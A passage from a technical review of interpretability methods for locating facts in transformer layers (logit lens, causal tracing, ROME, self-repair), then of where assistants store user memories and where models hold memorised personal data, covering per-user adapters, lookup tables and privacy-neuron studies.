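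In each model, swapping one or two neurons cut the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57 per cent. Many of the other candidates, which the unembedding matrix also linked to truth, had no effect or pushed towards the wrong verdict. Their top tokens showed what they wrote to the residual stream, but not whether the verdict depended on it.

Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that the lens ranks first at layer 10. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that this happens routinely. In five of seven model families, the vectors that neighbouring layers add point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If layer 12 adds (2, 0) and layer 13 adds (−0.5, 2.4), the similarity is about −0.2, and layer 13 removes a quarter of what layer 12 added.

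The average hides large differences between directions, since the next layer cancels some directions completely and strengthens others. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the opposition is a response to that contribution and not a coincidence. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. A concept that a lens finds at a single layer could be one of these features that later layers remove.

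GPT-2 does not show this pattern. Much of the work on the logit lens used GPT-2, so its readings may suggest that information lasts longer in other models than it does.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that a model needs to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

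1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one state, at one layer and position, with its clean value. They repeat this for every layer and position.

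The score for a state is the rise in the answer's probability between the second and third runs. If noise reduces the probability from 0.92 to zero and restoring one state raises it to 0.46, that state recovers half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2. On average, noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The new finding was the large effect in the middle layers, long before the answer.

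At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers also tried restoring a state while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that position corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So an early state helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it. The researchers proposed that these layers store facts about the subject, which is close to the account of recall that Geva and colleagues gave a year later.

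This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers matter, but it shows less precisely which ones do, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together when they trace feed-forward outputs. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on LessWrong, points out that restoring ten layers at a time does not identify a single layer that holds the fact.

### Editing a fact with ROME

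If the middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer. They treat W as a memory that maps keys to values, where a key is the full list of neuron activations for a subject. In the 2020 account, by contrast, each neuron has its own key.

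To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k\*, the average of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". This second condition is meant to stop the model from forgetting what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, ROME replaces W with

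W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. The matrix C records how neuron activations vary together across Wikipedia text, and using it reduces the damage to other memories.

Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix, that k\* is (1, 1, 0), and that the edit must change the layer's output for this key by (−2, 2). For any other key k, the output then changes by that vector times (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*). A subject with the key (0, 0, 1) has no overlap with k\*, so its output stays the same. A subject with the key (1, 0, 0) gets half the change, (−1, 1), which shows how an edit to one fact can also affect similar subjects.

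Meng and colleagues created the CounterFact dataset to measure such spillover. For GPT-2, they counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer, and how often it still preferred the right one for similar subjects:

| Share of cases | New answer, original prompt | New answer, rephrased prompt | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
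| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. ROME changes facts in one direction only, so after an edit to the Space Needle's location, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" would need a separate edit.

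The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and positions. It worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this as confirmation that the middle layers store the facts.

### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing scores and editing success also agree for individual facts. Such edits work well at layers 4 to 9 of the 28-layer GPT-J, but tracing scores often peaked in other layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact whose score peaks at layer 18 should be easier to change there than at layer 6.

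They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. The rewrite score is the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves, so raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. They compared this score with the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered at the same layer.

The correlation between the tracing score and the rewrite score was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing score alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

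ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and editing success when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, or when they used other editing methods. Across all the combinations of methods and goals they tried, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

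Those goals included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to whatever the model had given under noise. Tracing helped little with any of them. It helped most, adding only about 3 points, when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, which closely copies the conditions of causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to another layer might then override the information built up over five or ten layers. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues still find this puzzling because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters.

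Their other answer is that tracing identifies which states carry the fact during a run, while editing shows which weights an engineer can change to alter the model's output. On this view, the tracing results can be right without showing where to edit, and a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. ROME could rewrite the same fact at eight of the nine layers tested, and the model is unlikely to have stored it in all eight.

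In a small comparison on GPT-2, *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Chun and Hur, 2024) reports that causal tracing helps to choose a layer when a fact is concentrated in a few layers. They found a gradient-based method more useful when the fact is spread out. However, Hase and colleagues had already repeated their own analysis on facts with concentrated tracing scores and got nearly identical results.

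Tracing can also fail in image generators. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that tracing located knowledge in the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion models but failed to pinpoint it in newer models such as SD-XL. Hochman and colleagues found that models can recall most facts through more than one sequence of layers, which fits the idea that no single layer is the obvious one to edit.

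### Self-repair

Ablating a layer can change how the rest of the model behaves, which complicates what seems to be a more direct test of whether the layer matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the top token's logit with the fall in that logit after they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt.

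For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone should cause, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more than usual. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the top token's score, lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model.

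The two kinds of response are easy to confuse. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", and consider two models:

| | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Later component, normal run | Adds 0 | Subtracts 0.7 |
| Later component, head ablated | Adds 0.7 | Adds 0 |
| Head's direct contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in logit when the head is ablated | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Combined contribution in a normal run | 1 | 0.3 |

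Direct logit attribution and ablation give the same pair of numbers in both models. In the model with a backup, the ablation score understates the head's importance in a normal run. In the model with erasure, direct logit attribution overstates the head's contribution, because a later component always removes most of it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates misleading attributions of this kind in a four-layer model.

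Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads while models ran on ordinary text. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated head, occurred in models of different families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

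Part of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the other contributions grow, even though no component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may explain around 30 per cent of self-repair, but they consider this figure rough. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent in their true-or-false task.

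Partial repair can almost completely hide the most important components, though Rushing and Nanda argue that it rarely does, since a few components matter far more than the rest. In GPT-2 Small, three heads contribute heavily to choosing the right name in prompts like the one about John and Mary. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the right name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

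To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone. This ranking would put one of the eight known backups above a head outside that group 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

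Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such components switch on at all. In their true-or-false task, they changed the signal from the main neurons in steps instead of deleting it. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B normally worked against the right verdict, with a score of −2.1. This effect shrank as they weakened the signal, and when they reversed the signal strongly enough, the neuron supported the verdict, reaching +3.9. Within the range of normal activations, the contributions of 68 of 81 neurons and other directions changed roughly linearly. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it.

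On this account, much of self-repair comes from an opposing effect that was already present before the intervention, as in the erasure column of the table. The evidence is good for this task, because lines fitted to three steps also predicted the results at steps in between. It doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere, since the researchers selected candidates for their links to words about truth.

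### How well do the methods support interventions?

If a method has correctly identified how a model represents a topic, strengthening that representation should make the model write about it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used this test to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes. They tested four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, on ten simple topics such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco. The 210 prompts were open-ended enough that almost any topic could follow.

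To intervene with a lens, the researchers converted a state into token scores and raised the topic's score above all the others. They then used an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix to convert the scores back into a state. To intervene with a probe, they added its learned direction to the state. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model also rated how coherent the text was.

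The probes detected every topic with 100 per cent accuracy, but adding their directions to the state controlled the output poorly and required much larger changes. The researchers think the probes had often learned features that accompanied the topic in the training sentences, rather than the topic itself. With sparse autoencoders, the problem was wrong labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans, so it only sometimes produced text about coffee.

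Of the four methods, the two lenses did best. The logit lens succeeded around 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens around 60 per cent, while keeping the text about as coherent as usual. Asking the model to talk about the topic produced a better combination of success and coherence than any of the four.

The test favours the lenses, because success meant producing a particular word and a lens intervention directly raises that word's score. No method did consistently well on harder goals, such as religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The researchers could not use the logit lens for French, because it works on individual tokens and no single token represents writing in French.

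The steering directions based on sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those based on the lenses, even when both made the model mention the topic. So a direction that steers a model is not necessarily the one the model normally uses.

### Checks for a claim about location

The right test depends on what a researcher claims about a layer:

- If the claim is that the model uses some information there, the researcher has to change the information and measure the model's answer, not another lens reading. Rushing and Nanda advise against overwriting activations with zeros, which can greatly change the normalisation. They suggest holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. Trying several strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did, can reveal a counterweight that a single deletion would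 make look like a backup.
- If the claim is that a component is unimportant, its ablation should still have little effect after the researcher has removed the components known to matter. A control helps here too. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the known backups no longer stood out.
- If the claim is that a layer stores a fact, restoring the layer's input but not its output should fail to bring the answer back. Even that would not rule out that the layer only processes a fact stored elsewhere, and a successful edit would not settle the matter either.
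- If the claim is that a layer is the best one to edit, the researcher has to edit other layers as well and compare the results fact by fact. Hase and colleagues note that many studies edit only the place their method suggests, which cannot show whether another place would have worked as well or better. The comparison should include rephrased prompts and similar subjects.

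## Where is a fact about one user held when an assistant remembers it?

Researchers have to search for the layers that hold a fact a model learned in training. A company that gives its assistant a memory chooses the place itself. There are four main options:

| Place | What the company stores | What changes in the network | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text, such as a list of notes | No weights, only the activations in that run | Erasing the text and every copy of it |
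| Per-user LoRA adapter | A file of weight changes for one user | Many matrices, at every position | Erasing the file, or retraining it to remove one fact |
| Shared weights | The altered model | One or more layers, for every user | Reversing the edit or making another one |
| Addressable table | A few table rows per fact | Positions where the last few tokens match the fact's address | Restoring the original rows |

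*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, calls information in a model's weights implicit memory and information the model retrieves from outside explicit memory. Per-user adapters and table rows blur this distinction, because they are weights that a company can keep in a separate file and load for one person.

### Notes in the prompt

According to Li (2026) in *User as Engram*, deployed assistants mostly use two methods to remember facts about a user. In one, software extracts facts from conversations into a text file and puts the whole file in the prompt. In the other, a search system finds the facts relevant to each question and adds only those to the prompt.

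Neither arrangement changes the model's weights. During a run, the residual stream holds the fact at the note's token positions, and attention heads can copy it from there to the answer, as in the earlier test with the name of a user's dog. After the run, the layers that used the fact store nothing about the user.

Erasing the note may not delete the fact. A search system may still have a vector computed from the note, and a server may have saved attention's intermediate results for reuse. If the original conversation survives, the software could extract the fact again.

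A search can also miss the right note. Li took 34 invented facts about each of 20 users and asked questions that required some reasoning, such as working out an age from a year of birth. The top three search results contained everything needed for 62 per cent of the questions. When Li added other people's facts to bring the total to 1,000, this fell to 9 per cent. The test is harsh, because an assistant would normally search only its own user's notes, and the added facts were of the same kinds as the user's own. The table-based memory in the same comparison held only the user's 34 facts.

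### An adapter for each user

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are much smaller than W. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, B might have 64 columns and A 64 rows. Storing the change then takes about 98,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Li trained one such adapter per user on that user's facts, changing the attention matrices in every layer. In a 12-layer model, each user's adapter took up 14.2 MB, however many facts it held.

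The company can load a user's adapter only for that user's requests, and can erase everything in it by deleting one file. But the file has no separate part for each fact. If the woman with the cardiologist wanted the assistant to forget only Dr Okafor, the company would have to retrain her adapter without that fact or try to remove it with further training.

With an adapter, a model could usually repeat facts but often failed to use them. A model with 1.22 billion parameters answered 99 per cent of direct questions correctly but only 6 per cent of indirect ones. The result depends heavily on the model, though. When Li trained adapters for four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average score on indirect questions rose by 9 to 22 percentage points. Adapters worsened results for at most 20 per cent of users, compared with 85 per cent in the small model.

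### Edits to weights that everyone shares

ROME and similar methods write a fact into weights that process every user's requests. That suits public facts, such as a new head of state, better than private ones.

Making many edits can also damage a model's other knowledge. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 factual edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 68.5-billion-parameter model. Before editing, the model preferred the right answer for similar subjects 86.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 63.5 per cent with MoEEdit, a descendant of ROME, and to 43.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods changed feed-forward weights in layer 7.

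An engineer who has saved the exact change to the weights can subtract it later. But this could disturb any edits made since, because they were made to weights that included the change.

### A table that the model looks up by its last few tokens

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, a large table of vectors inside a transformer. The model learns the vectors in training along with its other weights. At each token position, a lookup works as follows, with the numbers from Li's version:

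1. The model takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Eight hash functions turn each of these two sequences into row numbers. A hash function is a fixed calculation that always gives the same number for the same input.
3. The model reads the resulting 16 rows and joins them into one vector, e.
4. Two trained matrices turn e into a key, W_K e, and a value, W_V e.
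5. A gate, α, compares the key with the residual stream h, and the model adds α W_V e to the stream.

The formula for the gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here d is the length of the residual stream, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the expression in brackets is −4.2, the gate is almost closed, at about 0.015. If it is 4.6, the gate is about 0.99 and nearly the whole value gets through. (The original design also has a small step that mixes in values from neighbouring positions.)

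A table row's address depends only on the tokens, so anyone with the hash functions can work out which rows the model will look up for a sentence before running it. Finding out which texts activate a feed-forward neuron's key takes experiments.

There is good evidence that models store factual knowledge in these tables. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, it kept 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. Some of the loss could come from running the model in a way it was not trained to run, though that would not easily explain why reading comprehension fell so little.

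In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has table lookups in layers 2 and 15. Setting the tables to zero reduced its accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. For "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the table contributed most at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", where the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26, compared with 0.035 at "The".

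### Writing one user's facts into the table

DeepSeek had released only the code for Engram when Li started work, so Li trained four small models, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. These models store less of their knowledge in their lookup tables than DeepSeek's do, and they retained 93 per cent of their factual recall with the lookups switched off.

Suppose a user's doctor is called Patel. The fact's trigger is the prompt "My doctor's name is Dr.", which the model should complete with "Patel". Li changes only the 16 rows that the model reads at the end of that prompt.

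The simplest method calculates rows whose value points towards the row for "Patel" in the unembedding matrix. It takes less than a millisecond, but with 100 facts active at once in a 12-layer model, the right answer came first only 6 per cent of the time. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the rows to make the answer more likely, raised this to 38 per cent when Li optimised each fact separately and to 68 per cent when Li optimised them all together. With 1,000 facts, joint optimisation reached only 35 per cent. Li attributes the decline to interference between a user's rows, since recall stayed at 98 per cent or higher when each of the 1,000 facts had rows to itself.

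The rows from gradient descent worked better than the simple method's but looked less like the answer. In the 20-layer model, their cosine similarity with the answer's unembedding row was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.59 for the simple method's values. The logit lens would therefore show the answer less clearly in the more effective rows. One reason they work better is that they open the gate further. At the trigger, the gate rose from 0.02 to 0.99 with gradient descent, but only to 0.59 with the simple method. The gradient descent rows may also use the layers above.

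Recall depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. After Li stored a doctor's name under "My doctor's name is Dr.", the smallest model also ranked the name first for "My GP is Dr.", which ends in the same tokens. For "Who is my doctor? Dr.", the name ranked 55th. A favourite spice stored under "My favorite spice is" ranked 1,400th after "I love the spice". Storing a fact under every expected wording solves this, but requires someone to anticipate those wordings.

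The addresses could lead the model to give the doctor's name when it shouldn't, or omit it when it should. "My dentist's name is Dr." ends the same way as the doctor's trigger, so the model would read most or all of the same rows. Only the gate, which also depends on the context, could then prevent the error. In a letter that begins "Dear Dr.", the model would read different rows and might leave the name out.

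### How far the change spreads

To see what else an edit changes, Li measured how much the residual stream differed before and after the edit at every layer and position. Across 16 facts, a row edit changed only the trigger position, from the lookup layer upwards, and the change at every other position was exactly zero. An adapter trained on one of these facts changed every position in every layer. It also changed the states for an unrelated prompt, "The capital of France is".

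The zeros depend partly on where the trigger is. Its last token is also the last token of the prompt, and attention can't carry information backwards. The edit stays in one position only until the model writes its next token. After that, later positions can attend to the trigger and the change can spread to them. This is not a fault, since the rest of the answer may depend on the name.

A personal adapter also harmed predictions of unrelated text far more than a user's table rows did. Li measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the 1.22-billion-parameter model started at 0.73. A personal adapter added an average of 1.784 over 20 users, more than tripling the figure, while a user's table rows added 0.00005.

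Some difference is inevitable, because an adapter takes part in every computation, while unrelated text rarely contains a trigger. But the size of the gap partly reflects how Li trained the adapters. They had a rank of 64 (B had 64 columns), although a rank of 8 was enough for full recall in a separate test with 100 facts. In another test, where all users shared one adapter, a rank of 64 did 2.7 times as much damage to unrelated text as a rank of 16. Smaller or more carefully trained personal adapters would probably do less harm.

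### Keeping users apart

Between requests, each user's rows are stored in a separate file, which takes about 88 KB for 100 facts. When the user asks something, the server copies that user's rows into the table, runs the model and then restores the original rows. Another user's request therefore runs on a table that does not contain the first user's facts.

Li also proposes keeping many users' rows in one table, reasoning that their facts have different addresses. This fails when two people use the same words, because anyone who says "My doctor's name is Dr." needs the same rows. In one test, recall of a user's facts fell from 64 to 8 per cent after Li added a second user whose facts followed the same templates. In a separate leakage test with all users' rows in the table, 46 per cent of the probes produced another user's fact. The rate was 6 per cent when the server swapped the rows for each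 request, and Li attributes those cases to users who happened to share an answer.

If each user's facts are stored in a separate file, the company can delete everything about a user by erasing that file. Deleting a single fact is easy if no other fact uses its rows. If joint optimisation has made several facts depend on the same row, the company has to recalculate that row for the facts that remain.

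Cai and colleagues instead keep one vector for each edited sequence of two to four tokens, and that vector accumulates the changes from every edit. This arrangement suits public facts better. To remove one fact exactly, an engineer would need a record of how much its edit contributed to each vector, and would have to check any later edits that built on it.

### Joining two facts

A model can recall two facts from a table and still fail to combine them. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the user's doctor worked. The model recalled the separate facts 99.2 per cent of the time. It answered the combined question 90.6 per cent of the time when the question ended in the same words as the second fact's trigger, and 12.9 per cent otherwise. A question about "my doctor" does not contain "Patel works at", so the model never reads the rows that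 lead to "Globex".

Li adds one adapter that all users share. It is trained on ten other people's data to answer questions from a list of facts, while each user's own facts stay in the table. On indirect questions, the combination scored 44 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the table alone and 6 per cent for personal adapters. A repeat with a different random start scored 35 per cent. The shared adapter also raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, so the design loses some of the table's main advantage.

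Another option is to let the model write out its reasoning. Cai and colleagues tested questions that combined two to four facts, at least one of which they had edited. Compared with answering directly, reasoning step by step raised accuracy from 9.5 to 36.9 per cent for two facts and from 5.5 to 15.1 per cent for four. They attribute this to the intermediate answers, which add words to the text that trigger the next lookup. Once the model has written "Patel works at", for example, it can read the rows for "Globex". Accuracy was still low, even though a case counted as correct if the model got any one of several wordings right.

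### Layer 2 or layer 11?

Each of Li's models has two lookups, one at layer 2 and one higher up. To test whether depth matters, Li wrote the same 16 facts into either the upper or the lower lookup of two models, using 15 steps of gradient descent each time:

| | Lookup layers | Recall from the upper lookup | Recall from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer model, 1.22 billion parameters | 2 and 11 | 100% | 25% |
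| 12-layer model, 625 million parameters | 2 and 7 | 100% | 31% |

Li concludes that such edits work only near the end of the network, where the model's next-token prediction is mostly fixed. But layer 11 of 20 and layer 7 of 12 are only just past the middle. The supporting evidence comes from applying the logit lens to an 8-layer model. At layer 3, the readings were closer to the final output than in a similar model without a table. This doesn't show that the 20-layer model's prediction is nearly fixed by layer 11.

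The drop in recall is large, but 25 per cent of 16 facts is only four. More optimisation might also have improved recall from layer 2. With the same effort, writing in the middle of these models worked much better than writing near the bottom.

This is compatible with the finding that early layers enrich the subject of a sentence with related facts, because the two findings concern different positions. Enrichment happens at the subject, such as "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", and has to happen before attention heads read that position. Li applies the edit at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the answer, so no attention head has to bring the information there. The edit only has to persist through the layers above. An edit at layer 2 of 20 passes through 18 more layers, which can alter or cancel it.

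Other studies fit this explanation. Cai and colleagues edit LongCat-Flash-Lite before its first layer, at the last token of the subject's name. After 2,000 edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one 99.5 per cent of the time, and 97.0 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. The right token ranked first 97.3 and 93.7 per cent of the time, respectively. Switching off the changes for one fact tended to bring back the old answer, while switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect. Very early edits can therefore work well at the subject's position, at least in a much larger model.

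Early lookups also work best when a model learns to use them from the start. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of a 12-layer model with a single table at different layers. The model predicted best with the table at layer 2, and deeper tables helped less. The researchers suggest that with an early lookup, the model doesn't have to assemble a name from its tokens. At layer 1, attention has not yet supplied the context that the gate needs.

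At the other extreme, *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) adds a remembered answer at layer 35 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. The added vector is the answer's row from the unembedding matrix, and because almost no layers remain, it can raise the answer's logit almost directly. Wind had to limit the addition to the first generated token, because otherwise the model kept repeating the answer. The system found the right fact in 57.6 per cent of 132 tests, but most errors came from a component that misidentified relations, so this figure is weak evidence about the choice of layer.

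The position of the edit is therefore the most likely explanation for the different results, but the studies also used different models and methods. A direct test would write the same facts into one model at both positions and both depths. Neither Li nor Cai and colleagues ran this test.

Personal facts would complicate such a test. The subjects in Cai and colleagues' experiments have names, such as Danielle Darrieux, which give the early layers something distinctive to enrich. In "My doctor's name is Dr.", the user appears only as "My", which is the same for every user.

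## Can a layer reading show where personal memory sits?

A company that stores Dr Okafor's name in a note, an adapter or a table knows where the name is. No such record exists for personal data that a model memorised in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. Each training step can adjust nearly all of the model's weights at once, and nobody chooses which weights will hold an email address from an old web page.

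Language models do memorise personal information. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave Pythia models the text that preceded each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the original documents. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent.

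Jia and colleagues describe two rival hypotheses about where transformers store knowledge in general. One emphasises the feed-forward layers, and the other holds that attention matters more. Researchers looking for personal data have tried both.

### Privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for personal data in individual feed-forward neurons. They took BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on emails from the energy company Enron. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the probability of the private text was to the activation at each step. They called the highest-scoring neurons "privacy neurons" and tried to remove the data by setting these neurons' activations to zero.

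Their main measure, exposure, depends on where the model ranks the right phone number among all possible numbers. Each point of exposure lost puts the right number twice as far down the list. Zeroing 200 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78, which typically put the right number about 60 times further down. But zeroing random neurons caused about half that drop, and a copy of BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of only 1.58.

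The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. In the training emails, the phone numbers followed "Contact me at". With that prompt, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77, but with "My phone number is" it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96. When Wu and colleagues zeroed 2,000 neurons to remove 1,000 items at once, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03.

Most of the privacy neurons were in layers 10 to 12. However, the score measures a neuron's effect on the output, and neurons in the top layers affect the output most directly. The method could therefore be finding where BERT writes out a number that lower layers supplied, rather than where it stores the number.

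Using a different search method, *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) reports a different result, a small set of neurons spread across all layers, mostly in the feed-forward parts, and specific to certain categories of personal data. A neuron that helps the model produce phone numbers in general would be a poor place to look for one woman's number, and removing it could affect the model's recall of other people's numbers. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar problem in work by Chang and colleagues, who found that removing the neurons behind one memorised text often damaged the model's memory of others.

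### Bypassing attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested attention instead. They used six models from the GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 15,000 memorised passages for each family. They made every position attend only to itself in one layer at a time, so attention in that layer could no longer bring in information from earlier words. They did not change the feed-forward layers.

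Bypassing attention in an early layer ruined the models' text. Bypassing it in the last quarter of the layers (18 to 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B) greatly reduced verbatim recall but hardly affected scores on general tests. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation.

The result fits the account of factual recall in which upper attention heads fetch an answer that lower layers have prepared. If so, the bypass would block retrieval but leave the stored text in place. The experiment can't rule out storage in early layers either, because a model that no longer writes coherent text can't recite anything. Menta and colleagues also derived a mathematical bound that suggests a change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones.

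The effect was also weaker in larger models, and the researchers tested only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. After one wrong token, the model continues from its own mistake, so a small disturbance can spoil a 50-token passage that the model could still produce under other conditions. The passages also contained no private information, according to the paper, so it is unknown whether phone numbers behave the same way.

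### Removing names, phone numbers and email addresses

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for the connections between attention heads and other components that matter most when a model leaks personal data. They fine-tuned six small GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They built 1,000 pairs of texts each for names, locations and race. In one pair, for example, police arrest someone in Berlin in the first text and in New York in the second. The researchers used the differences between a model's runs on the two texts to score every connection, then ablated the connections that scored highly for all three types of data.

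Hughes and colleagues measured leaks by having each model write 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. In GPT2-Medium, the share of the training set's personal data that appeared in these texts fell from 8.5 to 1.2 per cent, while perplexity rose only from about 9 to 10. The paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction across models, of up to 65 per cent. They infer that the leaks come from identifiable connections, not from the whole network.

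The important layers differed from model to model. In GPT2-Medium they included layers 14 to 16, in Llama-3.2-1B they were layer 9 and some later ones, and in both Qwen3 models they included layer 0. Within one model, the circuits for two types of data shared 54 to 96 per cent of their components but only 23 to 50 per cent of their connections. So the same heads seem to help with several kinds of personal data but to be connected in different ways. These results describe categories of data, averaged over many people, and don't show where a model stores information about one applicant to the court.

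Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, did not try to find a few responsible layers, citing the evidence that localisation has not helped with editing. They edited every feed-forward layer, and decided how much to change each one with a calculation related to direct logit attribution. If m_1, m_2 and so on are the feed-forward outputs at the last position and x_L is the final residual stream, layer l gets a weight proportional to

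(m_1 + m_2 + … + m_l) · x_L / (x_L · x_L)

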